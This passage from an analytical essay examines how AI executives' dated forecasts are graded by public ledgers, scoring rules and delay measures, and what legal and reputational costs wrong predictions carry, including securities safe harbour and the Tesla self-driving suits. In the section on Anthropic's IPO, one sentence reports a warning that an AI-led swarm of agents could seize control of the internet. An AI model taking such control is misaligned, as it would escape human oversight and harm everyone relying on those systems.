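A later figure helps estimate how late the prediction was. *When AI builds itself* (2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. If the share rose steadily from 50% in October 2025 to 80% in May and continued at that pace, it would have reached 90% around the end of July 2026, 16 to 17 months after Amodei spoke. Shares usually rise more slowly as they approach 100%. If the ratio of AI-written to human-written code grew at a constant rate instead, 90% would have come in September 2026,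 after 18 months. Redwood Research had expected nine to fifteen months. These dates are rough because the 50% and 80% figures come from different people and may not measure quite the same thing.

Amodei's prediction also looks less foolish than the verdict "false" suggests when the starting point is considered. If AI wrote 5% of Anthropic's merged code in early 2025, a forecast of no change would have missed October's figure of 50% by 45 percentage points, while Amodei's forecast of 90% missed it by 40. He badly overestimated the speed of the change but was right that a very large one was beginning.

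Amodei gave no probability for his prediction that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, so Redwood Research inferred one. The range suggests a median of about four and a half months, and perhaps a 65% chance that it would happen within six. A 65% forecast of something that does not happen has a Brier score of 0.42, which is worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would get. Redwood Research's writer thinks he would have beaten Amodei by "a little over 1 bit", meaning he would have given the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability that Amodei's forecast did.

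In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for certain Meta projects. Taylor quotes him among the predictions still to be checked. Zuckerberg specified whose code he meant and excluded autocomplete, which would have been the easiest way to inflate the figure. His prediction would have been easier to check if he had also said how to measure the share of code written by AI.

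### How the public ledgers mark them

Several websites now list AI predictions and mark them right or wrong. Most do not name their owners, so readers can judge the sites only by their methods.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed eleven forecasts in September 2026, five of them settled. It counted one hit and four misses. The hit was a bet by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses were the predictions by Amodei, Musk and Altman, and a 2016 prediction by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Hassabis's prediction of AGI in five to ten years was still pending.

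Five results are too few to establish a success rate, and the site chose the forecasts because they were striking. Taylor also found that most of the predictions she checked had overestimated AI, and she points out that people who make striking predictions about next year tend to expect a lot of AI. Forecasts that 2025 would be fairly ordinary seldom get onto a list.

The ledger also changes some predictions when it grades them. Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, so people should stop training them. The ledger grades him on whether AI had displaced radiologists and cites the growth in their numbers, which settles whether his advice about training was right but not whether deep learning outperformed them. Two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, check the ledger's verdicts without seeing each other's answers. Grok belongs to Musk's company, so it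 would be an odd choice for checking his predictions.

Amodei's prediction has drifted in the same way. In October 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) linked it to a report that coding agents produce more code but not more finished software. That is a reason to think the 90% matters less than it sounds, but not that it is false. Taylor marked the prediction "False in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines is not a relevant measure. But Amodei had predicted a share of the code, not a gain in output.

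Hedged predictions are also hard to grade. Altman said that agents "may" join the workforce in 2025, which can't strictly be wrong. Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard* marks another of his claims, that AGI could arrive by 2025, as wrong, while noting that he "used equivocal language" and arguing that the claim still shaped market expectations. That is a fair complaint about his influence, but the grade treats "could" as "will". If he meant a 50% chance, he did no worse than a coin toss, and if he meant 10%, he did well. The scorecard also counts two versions of Musk's prediction for 2025, from December 2023 and April 2024, as separate failures, which penalizes him for repeating himself.

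The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) has only two categories, falsified and open, so it has no place for predictions that come true. Its curators supply deadlines that the speakers never gave. In 2016, for example, Andrew Ng, a founder of Google Brain, said AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second, "either now or in the near future", and the archive marks this false as of 2021. It also prints the remark about a machine with average human intelligence that *Life* attributed to Marvin Minsky, without mentioning that he denied it.

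Other ledgers are too generous. The AI Prophecy Index (2025) lists 56 predictions by three researchers and describes its verdicts as AI-assisted. It counts as confirmed a prediction that large technology companies would earn at least $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. Its evidence is the companies' combined cloud revenue of more than $270 billion, much of which has nothing to do with AI. It also states that the 2025 Olympiad gold medal required solving all six problems, but AI Forecast Ledger, quoting Google DeepMind, reports that the winning system solved five.

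### The same record, measured by delay

In his October 2026 review, Todd judged the executives much less harshly. He found that they were the main group that had been too optimistic over the previous 18 months, but "only a little". Someone who took an executive's prediction of six months to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Superforecasters, AI researchers and the public had mostly expected too little progress.

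Amodei's prediction can receive either verdict on the same facts. A ledger would record a miss, because AI did not write 90% of the code by September 2025. Under Todd's rule, the six months should have stretched to at most 18, and for Anthropic's merged code they probably came close to that limit.

Forecasts about mathematics show a starker contrast. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve an open problem on the scale of a Millennium Prize Problem until about 2054. Taylor's list includes a forecast Aidan McLau made the same year, which gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve one in 2025. OpenAI claimed a solution in September 2026, but mathematicians have not yet validated it, and doing so may take years.

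| Forecast | Hit or miss | Distance from September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% chance during 2025 | Miss | About nine months too early |
| 50% chance by 2054 | Hit | About 28 years too late |

Marking predictions as hits or misses penalises people for naming early dates but never for naming late ones, so anyone could get a perfect record by predicting that things will happen "by 2100".

Unlike either method, a proper scoring rule uses the probabilities, and it can be applied to several deadlines. If the researchers' 50% built up at a steady rate over thirty years, they gave about a 2% chance of a solution by the end of 2025 and 4.5% by the end of 2026. McLau's forecast implies at least 60% for both dates.

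- For the end of 2025, McLau's Brier score is 0.36 and the researchers' is below 0.001.
- For the end of 2026, his is at most 0.16 and theirs is 0.91.

McLau does better over the two dates, with a total of at most 0.52 against the researchers' 0.91. Had there been no solution by the end of 2026, his total would have been at least 0.72 and theirs almost zero. Scoring several dates penalizes McLau for his early date and the researchers for their late one.

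Todd's method can also make forecasters look more accurate than they are, because it can measure a delay only after the event has happened. Nobody has shown that AI is smarter than every person, so Musk's delay is still growing. A reader who accepts Jensen Huang's September 2026 announcement that AGI has arrived could call Musk about nine months late, but otherwise his error could be any size. Altman's prediction has no measurable delay, since he never said how many agents, or how large a change in output, would count. Leaving such claims out of an average would remove many of the worst predictions.

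Whether a delay is measured in months or as a multiple of the original forecast also matters. A year's delay sounds small, but it made Amodei's six months roughly three times as long. Herbert Simon's ten years for a chess champion became forty, four times as long, which nobody considers a small error. If Todd's rule of one to three times held for longer forecasts, Hassabis's "two to three years" of October 2026 would mean two to nine years, or 2028 to 2035. That range includes everything he said in December 2025. But the rule comes from predictions about the next few months, and there is no evidence yet that it holds for longer ones.

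The criticism that superforecasters expected AI progress to be far too slow is better supported in mathematics than in business. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had already passed $100 billion by July. Their forecast was at least five months too late, while Amodei's was too early, probably by more.

Todd was also one of the forecasters he graded. In 2025 he had argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and in the review he concludes that he underestimated the rate of progress. He does publish his own misses, including a forecast on FRI's panel that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It had reached 40% a year earlier. He attributes part of the error to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the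 fast trend and the slow one, and progress stayed on the fast one. Had it slowed, the superforecasters' predictions would have looked better than the executives'. The comparison covers eighteen months of a single trend, so it provides much less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests.

### OpenAI marks its own research intern

According to the AI Prophecy Index, Altman publicly committed OpenAI to an automated AI research intern by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and to a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had met the first target.

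OpenAI defined the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction, and noted that "people still set our research priorities". The company set the target, defined it, took the measurements and announced the result. Unlike most executives' predictions, the target had a date, and OpenAI declared success in the target month.

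OpenAI's definition leaves out the success rate, and the verdict depends on it. A system that completes three-day tasks 30% of the time could be said to do such tasks, but few people would hire an intern who failed that often. Naam calculates from OpenAI's own data that, at an 80% success rate, AI handles tasks of only about 16 minutes. OpenAI's statement and Naam's figure could both be correct if the AI often fails at the longer tasks, or if OpenAI picked tasks that suit it.

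"Under human direction" is just as open to interpretation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. If a system had a 50% chance of working for six hours without help, and each stretch were independent of the others, it would get through four stretches, or about three working days, only one time in sixteen (0.5⁴). This does not refute OpenAI's claim, since human interns need help too, but "direction" may include rescuing the system in the middle of a task, and outsiders can't tell how often that happened.

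An outside judge could have settled these points with a list of tasks fixed in advance and a required success rate. METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data, had the kind of access such a judge would need. OpenAI's March 2028 target is better suited to this kind of judging, because there is still time to define "researcher" before anyone knows whether the company will meet the target.

### Inside knowledge and the wish to be believed

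Executives see models months before the public does, along with internal measurements and plans that other forecasters don't have. In his commentary on METR's report about Anthropic, Zvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who notes that progress appears to be accelerating only when unreleased models are included. METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Six weeks before the report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5. METR's estimate of the increase was 1.9, which was closer to Anthropic's figure than to what the outsiders had expected, though not all of the increase was due to AI.

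AI executives also have reasons to exaggerate, because short timelines help them attract investors and staff and make their products seem important. Redwood Research adds that Amodei had an incentive to imply both that his earlier prediction was right and that AI was moving fast. Hassabis had another motive. According to Tom's Guide, he acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. Language meant to change people's behaviour may serve the public, but it is not a neutral estimate of probability.

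An executive's prediction provides some information even when it serves the company's interest. For example, a reader might think there is a 30% chance that powerful AI will arrive within three years. If an executive would predict this 95% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, hearing the prediction should raise the reader's estimate to about 40%. If an executive would say it will take longer 5% of the time when powerful AI was near and 40% of the time when it wasn't, hearing that should instead cut the estimate from 30% to about 5%. On these invented numbers, a statement against the company's interest should change the estimate far more than one in its favour, so Hassabis's "five to ten years" of December 2025 deserved more attention than his shorter dates.

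Repeated predictions carry even less weight if the date keeps getting later. Marcus, in *There are no heroes in commercial AI*, accuses Amodei and Altman of quietly pushing back their deadlines, and cites Amodei's statement in August 2023 that AGI was two to three years away. A reader of Todd's earlier article *The case for AGI by 2030* noticed that twenty months later Amodei was again saying two to three years. But Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that he said "2026 or 2027" at Davos in early 2025. Those dates are only about a year later than the ones his 2023 statement implied.

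Intelligibberish makes the same charge against Musk, claiming that every January he moves his date for AGI twelve months later. His quoted statements support a milder criticism. In April 2024 and again late that year, he expected AI smarter than any one person by the end of 2025. During 2025 he said that superintelligence might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure". His date held for more than a year before it slipped, but he then claimed certainty about something he had only guessed at before.

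An executive can also make a prediction about his own company come true. Amodei's staff decide how much to use Claude, and Redwood Research suspects that some of them use it as heavily as possible to learn how to get the most out of it. This would raise AI's share of the code without a matching gain in output. Redwood Research guesses that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code. AI's share of merged code therefore reflects the company's policy as well as the technology. An outside forecaster can't influence the result this way, but also lacks the executive's knowledge of the company's plans.

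Written statements by the companies may be more reliable than remarks in interviews. Redwood Research says it believes specific, precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models, because more safeguards against falsehood apply to them. It advises readers not to put much trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks. In a written forecast from 2025, OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026. If most of those solutions hold up, OpenAI's forecast was too cautious by about two years.

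In its most important written forecast, Anthropic said in 2025 that it expected powerful AI "in late 2026 or early 2027". It described this as AI that matches the intellectual abilities of Nobel laureates in most disciplines and can work on its own for days or weeks. This is far more specific than "AGI", though someone would still have to judge whether a system meets the standard in "most disciplines". Redwood Research feared in 2025 that Anthropic would admit a mistake late, if at all, instead of revising the forecast during 2026. It also worried that its criticism would discourage executives from making checkable predictions, and promised to praise those who make them and admit their errors.

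## What a wrong prediction costs an executive: securities law, wagers and reputation

A bad mark on an anonymous website does an executive very little harm. Shareholders can do more harm by suing a company and its chief executive for fraud if misleading statements lost them money. American law makes such suits hard to win when the statements were about the future.

### The safe harbour of 1995

In 1995 Congress created a "safe harbour" that protects companies and their officers from private lawsuits over forecasts. The U.S. Code's *§ 78u–5* gives three ways to qualify, and any one of them is enough:

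- the speaker identified the statement as forward-looking and added meaningful warnings about what could make the results differ;
- the statement was immaterial, meaning too unimportant to matter to an investor;
- the person suing fails to prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading.

Suppose a chief executive says that her company will sell a million robots by 2028 and lists the main obstacles. Securities law protects her because she gave those warnings. If she leaves them out, the law still protects her unless investors can prove that she knew the forecast was false. Read literally, the law would protect a forecast with warnings even if she didn't believe it, because the condition about warnings doesn't depend on what she knew. In an interview, she has to say that the statement is a forecast, that results might differ, and where to find the written warnings.

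The protection covers only private lawsuits, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, can still act. It also applies only to certain kinds of statement, chiefly financial projections, management's plans for its products, and the assumptions behind them. A prediction that AI will outsmart every human by a given year may not qualify unless a court treats it as one of those assumptions.

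The safe harbour also creates no duty to update a forecast. If an executive privately comes to expect human-level AI five years later than they had forecast, this law doesn't require them to announce the change.

### Companies that are about to list

The safe harbour excludes forecasts made "in connection with an initial public offering" (IPO), in which a company first sells shares to the public. A parallel provision of the Securities Act has the same exclusion. The safe harbour also applies only if the company was already filing regular reports with the SEC when the executive spoke.

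Both limits matter for AI companies. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026 to list its shares, and raised $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Dario Amodei's prediction about AI-written code and the company's written forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 both date from 2025, when Anthropic was private, so the safe harbour covers neither. Predictions he makes as head of a listed company can qualify for it.

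Private companies have another defence, the judge-made "bespeaks caution" doctrine, under which a forecast is not misleading if it comes with enough warnings. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) explains that both private and public companies can use the doctrine, and that warnings good enough for the safe harbour will almost certainly satisfy it.

Companies therefore have good reason to fill their filings with warnings. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing (28%) cover risks. SpaceX devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risks in the filing for its own offering, which raised $75 billion in June. In September Amodei had warned that an AI-led swarm of agents might be able to seize control of the internet within six to twelve months. The passages quoted from Anthropic's filing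 describe similar dangers that "could" happen, but give no dates.

SpaceX was also far more cautious in its filing than Musk, its chief executive, had been in public during the preceding weeks. Wang (2026) reports that the company told investors its plans for AI data centres in space and settlements on Mars relied on unproven technologies and might never be commercially viable. The filing is a good guide to what an executive will stand behind in court, but a poor source of forecasts that anyone can score.

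The law allows the SEC to lift the exclusion for IPOs by rule, without an act of Congress. In May 2026 its chairman, Paul Atkins, said he would welcome reform of the separate "gun-jumping" rules, which limit what companies may say while they prepare to list (Insurance Journal, *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs*, 2026). Changing those rules would let companies say more, but would not by itself protect them if their forecasts proved misleading.

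### The suit over Tesla's self-driving dates

Courts have examined Musk's predictions about self-driving cars more fully than any executive's predictions about AGI. Two benefit funds for public employees in Oakland County, Michigan, led a suit claiming that he and Tesla misled investors between 2019 and 2023 about the safety, abilities and progress of the company's driving software. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed it in September 2024. According to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024), she found that the safe harbour covered some of the statements, others were too general to support a suit, and others were not false when made.

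Courts treat statements that are too general to mislead anyone as "puffery", reasoning that no reasonable investor relies on vague corporate optimism. Electrek, a news site about electric cars, quotes the part of the order that lists eight statements about safety and timelines that Tesla's lawyers called puffery. A company that wants to avoid liability can therefore gain by being vague, but a forecast must be specific to pass the test of a clear outcome.

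The investors appealed and lost again in December 2025, in the Ninth Circuit's *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025). The three appeal judges held that the investors had not shown that the statements were false or that Musk had the required state of mind. They did not rely on puffery or the safe harbour.

| Type of statement | What Musk or Tesla claimed | Why the judges rejected the complaint |
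|---|---|---|
| Safety | The software made driving safer | Tesla had said that the software needed "a fully attentive driver", so the comparison was between a driver with it and a driver without it |
| Ability | It was "capable of zero intervention drives" | This did not mean full autonomy, and Musk had said he still had to intervene |
| Timeline | Full autonomy would arrive by the dates he suggested | At least four of the eight statements were opinions, and nothing showed that he disbelieved them or that the others were false at the time |

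The ruling on opinions follows *Omnicare*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision. A wrong opinion is not fraud in itself, but it can be if the speaker didn't hold it or, in some cases, left out important facts about its basis. The investors had to allege that Musk did not honestly believe full autonomy "was possible on his suggested timeline". An executive can easily meet that standard, because someone who gives an event a 10% chance also believes it is possible.

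A scoring rule would penalize such an executive for overstating his confidence. If he privately believes 10% and publicly says 90%, his expected Brier score is 0.8² + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.73, compared with 0.09 if he reports what he believes. Under the Ninth Circuit's wording, he could give either number without lying about whether the event was possible. To prove that he lied about the probability, investors need evidence of his private beliefs, and they usually need some of it before they can demand the company's documents.

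The best evidence against Musk here was a set of letters to California's vehicle regulator from late 2020 and March 2021. Tesla had confirmed to the regulator that he was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement". The judges said that letters written later could not show his earlier statements were false, and that Tesla had never called his timeline impossible.

The investors also had to support a strong inference that Musk intended to deceive them or was extremely reckless. They pointed to his close involvement in the engineering and his large share sales. The judges answered that the investors had not linked his involvement to any particular fact that contradicted his statements, and that he may have sold the shares to help buy Twitter. They also treated Tesla's repeated warnings that progress might be slower than planned as evidence against an intent to deceive.

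The ruling is not a binding precedent. The judges also left open whether Tesla could use the safe harbour, since the law excludes some companies recently subject to government fraud orders, and Tesla had settled a case with the SEC. Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026) reported in January that the panel had refused to rehear the appeal. By April other investors had also sued, and Ruscoe's *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals* (2026) reports that Tesla asked the court to dismiss their suit because the allegations were "nearly identical".

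An earlier ruling shows that a company can miss a precise target without being liable. In 2017 Tesla aimed to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of the year, and missed. The Ninth Circuit held in 2021 that the safe harbour protected the target because Tesla had given adequate warnings, as Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla* explains. Factory staff had told Musk that the goal was unreasonable, but the judges did not regard internal disagreement as proof of fraud.

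### False claims about the present

Companies have less legal protection when they describe what a product already does than when they make forecasts. The SEC's cases against "AI-washing", or exaggerating a firm's use of AI, have concerned claims of this kind. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they made false claims about their use of AI. In April 2025 the SEC sued the founder of the shopping app Nate, alleging that he told investors AI completed customers' purchases when workers were making them by hand.

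By this standard, Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of the code would be harder to challenge than his later statement that Claude already wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. Someone with access to the company's records could check the later statement once they had established which code he meant.

Two other cases about self-driving cars also depended on claims about the present. Investors accused General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise of overstating how ready their driverless cars were. In the March 2025 ruling, the judge distinguished technical terms, which are precise enough for a court to compare with the facts, from plain English. Law360's (2026) review of the ruling warns companies that technical terms can therefore count against them.

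Tesla's customers have brought their own suit under California consumer law. In August 2025 a judge let them sue as a group over the company's claim that its cars had all the hardware they needed for full self-driving, but not over a statement about a cross-country drive. Tushnet (2025), in *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*, explains that the judge treated the two differently because the hardware claim had been on Tesla's website from 2016 to 2024, whereas the customers could not show that the whole group had seen the other statement. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that forecasts are exempt from consumer law. The case has been on hold since January 2026 while Tesla appeals the decision to let customers sue as a group.

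An executive may owe no damages in a private suit even for a false statement about the present. In 2018 Musk tweeted that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. A judge ruled that his statements were reckless, but the jury cleared him, and the appeal court upheld the verdict. According to Drive Tesla Canada's *Court upholds verdict clearing Elon Musk and Tesla*, the investors who sued objected that the jury instructions had required them to prove he knew the statements were false.

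### Bets

A bet doesn't require anyone to prove what the forecaster believed. The best-known current bet about AI is between Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Under their terms, set out in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, a panel of judges will decide whether AI can perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice; if not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

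If Brundage cared only about the money, the bet would be worth taking only if he thought his chance of winning was above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. An early copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* shows 54 forecasters giving him a 17% chance. If AI falls short, a 91% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.83 and a 17% forecast will have 0.03. If Brundage wins, the scores will be 0.01 and 0.69.

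Three of the tasks seem to set a very high standard. One reader noted that few people can write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize or films worthy of an Oscar, or make discoveries worthy of a Nobel. If AI fails at all three, Brundage loses even if it completes all the other tasks. The judges will also have to decide what counts as Pulitzer quality, which is easier to dispute than the price of copper in the Simon–Ehrlich bet.

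The bet between Marcus and Brundage is still open, and Marcus cannot win before the end of 2027. It has an independent panel and a deadline, which few executives' predictions have. But Brundage had left OpenAI before he made the bet, so it does not bind any AI company.

Musk has had chances to bet on his own predictions. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered him a wager on the future of AI. In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, and Marcus challenged him again. Marcus's *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* describes how the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk does not appear to have accepted either offer.

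If each side had staked $10 million and Musk had believed he had a 60% chance of winning, he would have expected to gain $2 million. But that is little money to one of the richest people in the world, and losing a public bet to a critic would have been embarrassing, so his refusal is only weak evidence that he doubted the forecast. Bets discipline people best when the stake matters to them, and critics can't easily offer Musk a stake that does.

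A well-specified bet can also fail to test the prediction behind it. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Remmelt and Marcus (a different Marcus) staked $5,000 against $25,000 on whether the AI market would crash by the end of 2026, which implies a probability of about 17%. They defined a crash as at least two of three events: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, or a quarter in which Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell below $8.5 billion. Both AI companies' revenues are now far above those thresholds. At most one of the three conditions could still be met, so even a collapse in share prices this December would not count as a crash.

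Gary Marcus has another bet, with Nathan Young, on Waymo's robotaxis against Tesla's. Eight people on Metaculus (2025) gave Marcus a 66% chance of winning, and the question closes on 31 December 2026.

### Investors, customers and reputation

Investors do sometimes react to a missed target. Teslarati, a news site about Tesla, reports that the company's shares fell 6.8% when it missed its target of 5,000 Model 3s a week. But a carmaker that builds fewer cars than expected also earns less, so the shares would have fallen even if investors had forgiven Musk for being wrong. To isolate the penalty for the forecast, one would need to compare Tesla with a similar company that fell equally short of investors' expectations without having made a forecast.

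Musk's missed dates for self-driving have brought him years of litigation. When Tesla won the first dismissal in 2024, it still faced numerous other complaints and investigations over its marketing (Graf, 2024, *Tesla Defeats Investor Lawsuit Over Musk's Autopilot Marketing*). By then Musk had been promoting autonomy for more than ten years, and customers were still paying thousands of dollars for software that needed constant supervision.

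Investors do not seem to have abandoned the executives either. SpaceX's offering in June 2026 set a record, a few months after the end of 2025, by which Musk had predicted AI would be smarter than any one human. Anthropic broke that record in November. This is weak evidence that missed predictions do executives no harm, since investors were paying for rockets and fast-growing revenue, and might have paid even more if the companies' leaders had predicted more accurately.

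*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic lists the reputation of its chief executive, Amodei, among the risks to investors. A reputation can suffer for many reasons besides a wrong date, and nobody appears to have measured how much an executive loses in sales, investment or press coverage because of a failed AI forecast. Journalists still report the new predictions of people whose old ones failed, which suggests that failed forecasters lose little attention.

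### The case against heavier penalties

If the penalties for wrong predictions are so small, an obvious remedy is to increase them. The main objection is that executives would stop making predictions. Amanda Rose, a law professor, raised this objection with the SEC when it was considering whether to remove the safe harbour from companies that go public by merging with a listed shell company. She argued that excluding IPOs from the safe harbour has in practice deterred nearly all public disclosure of management's projections during IPOs, leaving reasonable investors worse off.

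The same could happen with forecasts about AI, where the public has an interest in hearing what executives expect. Warnings would probably be affected most. Suppose an executive thinks there is a 10% chance that next year's models will be able to cause a disaster. The public should hear this, but there is a 90% chance that the models won't have that ability. If courts or newspapers would then treat her warning as a false prediction, she would do better to keep quiet. An executive who predicted little change would rarely be punished.

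Fines for wrong forecasts would also encourage vague wording, which makes forecasts useless. Companies already write that things "could" happen in the documents that carry the most legal risk, and heavier penalties would probably spread that habit to interviews and essays.

These objections are much weaker against a duty to publish outcomes than against penalties for being wrong. A listed company could be required to publish its old dated predictions each year beside what happened, with no fine for the misses. Honest mistakes would do executives little harm, and investors could judge them by their track record. Some executives would still respond by giving no dates, so the public would lose some forecasts even under this rule.
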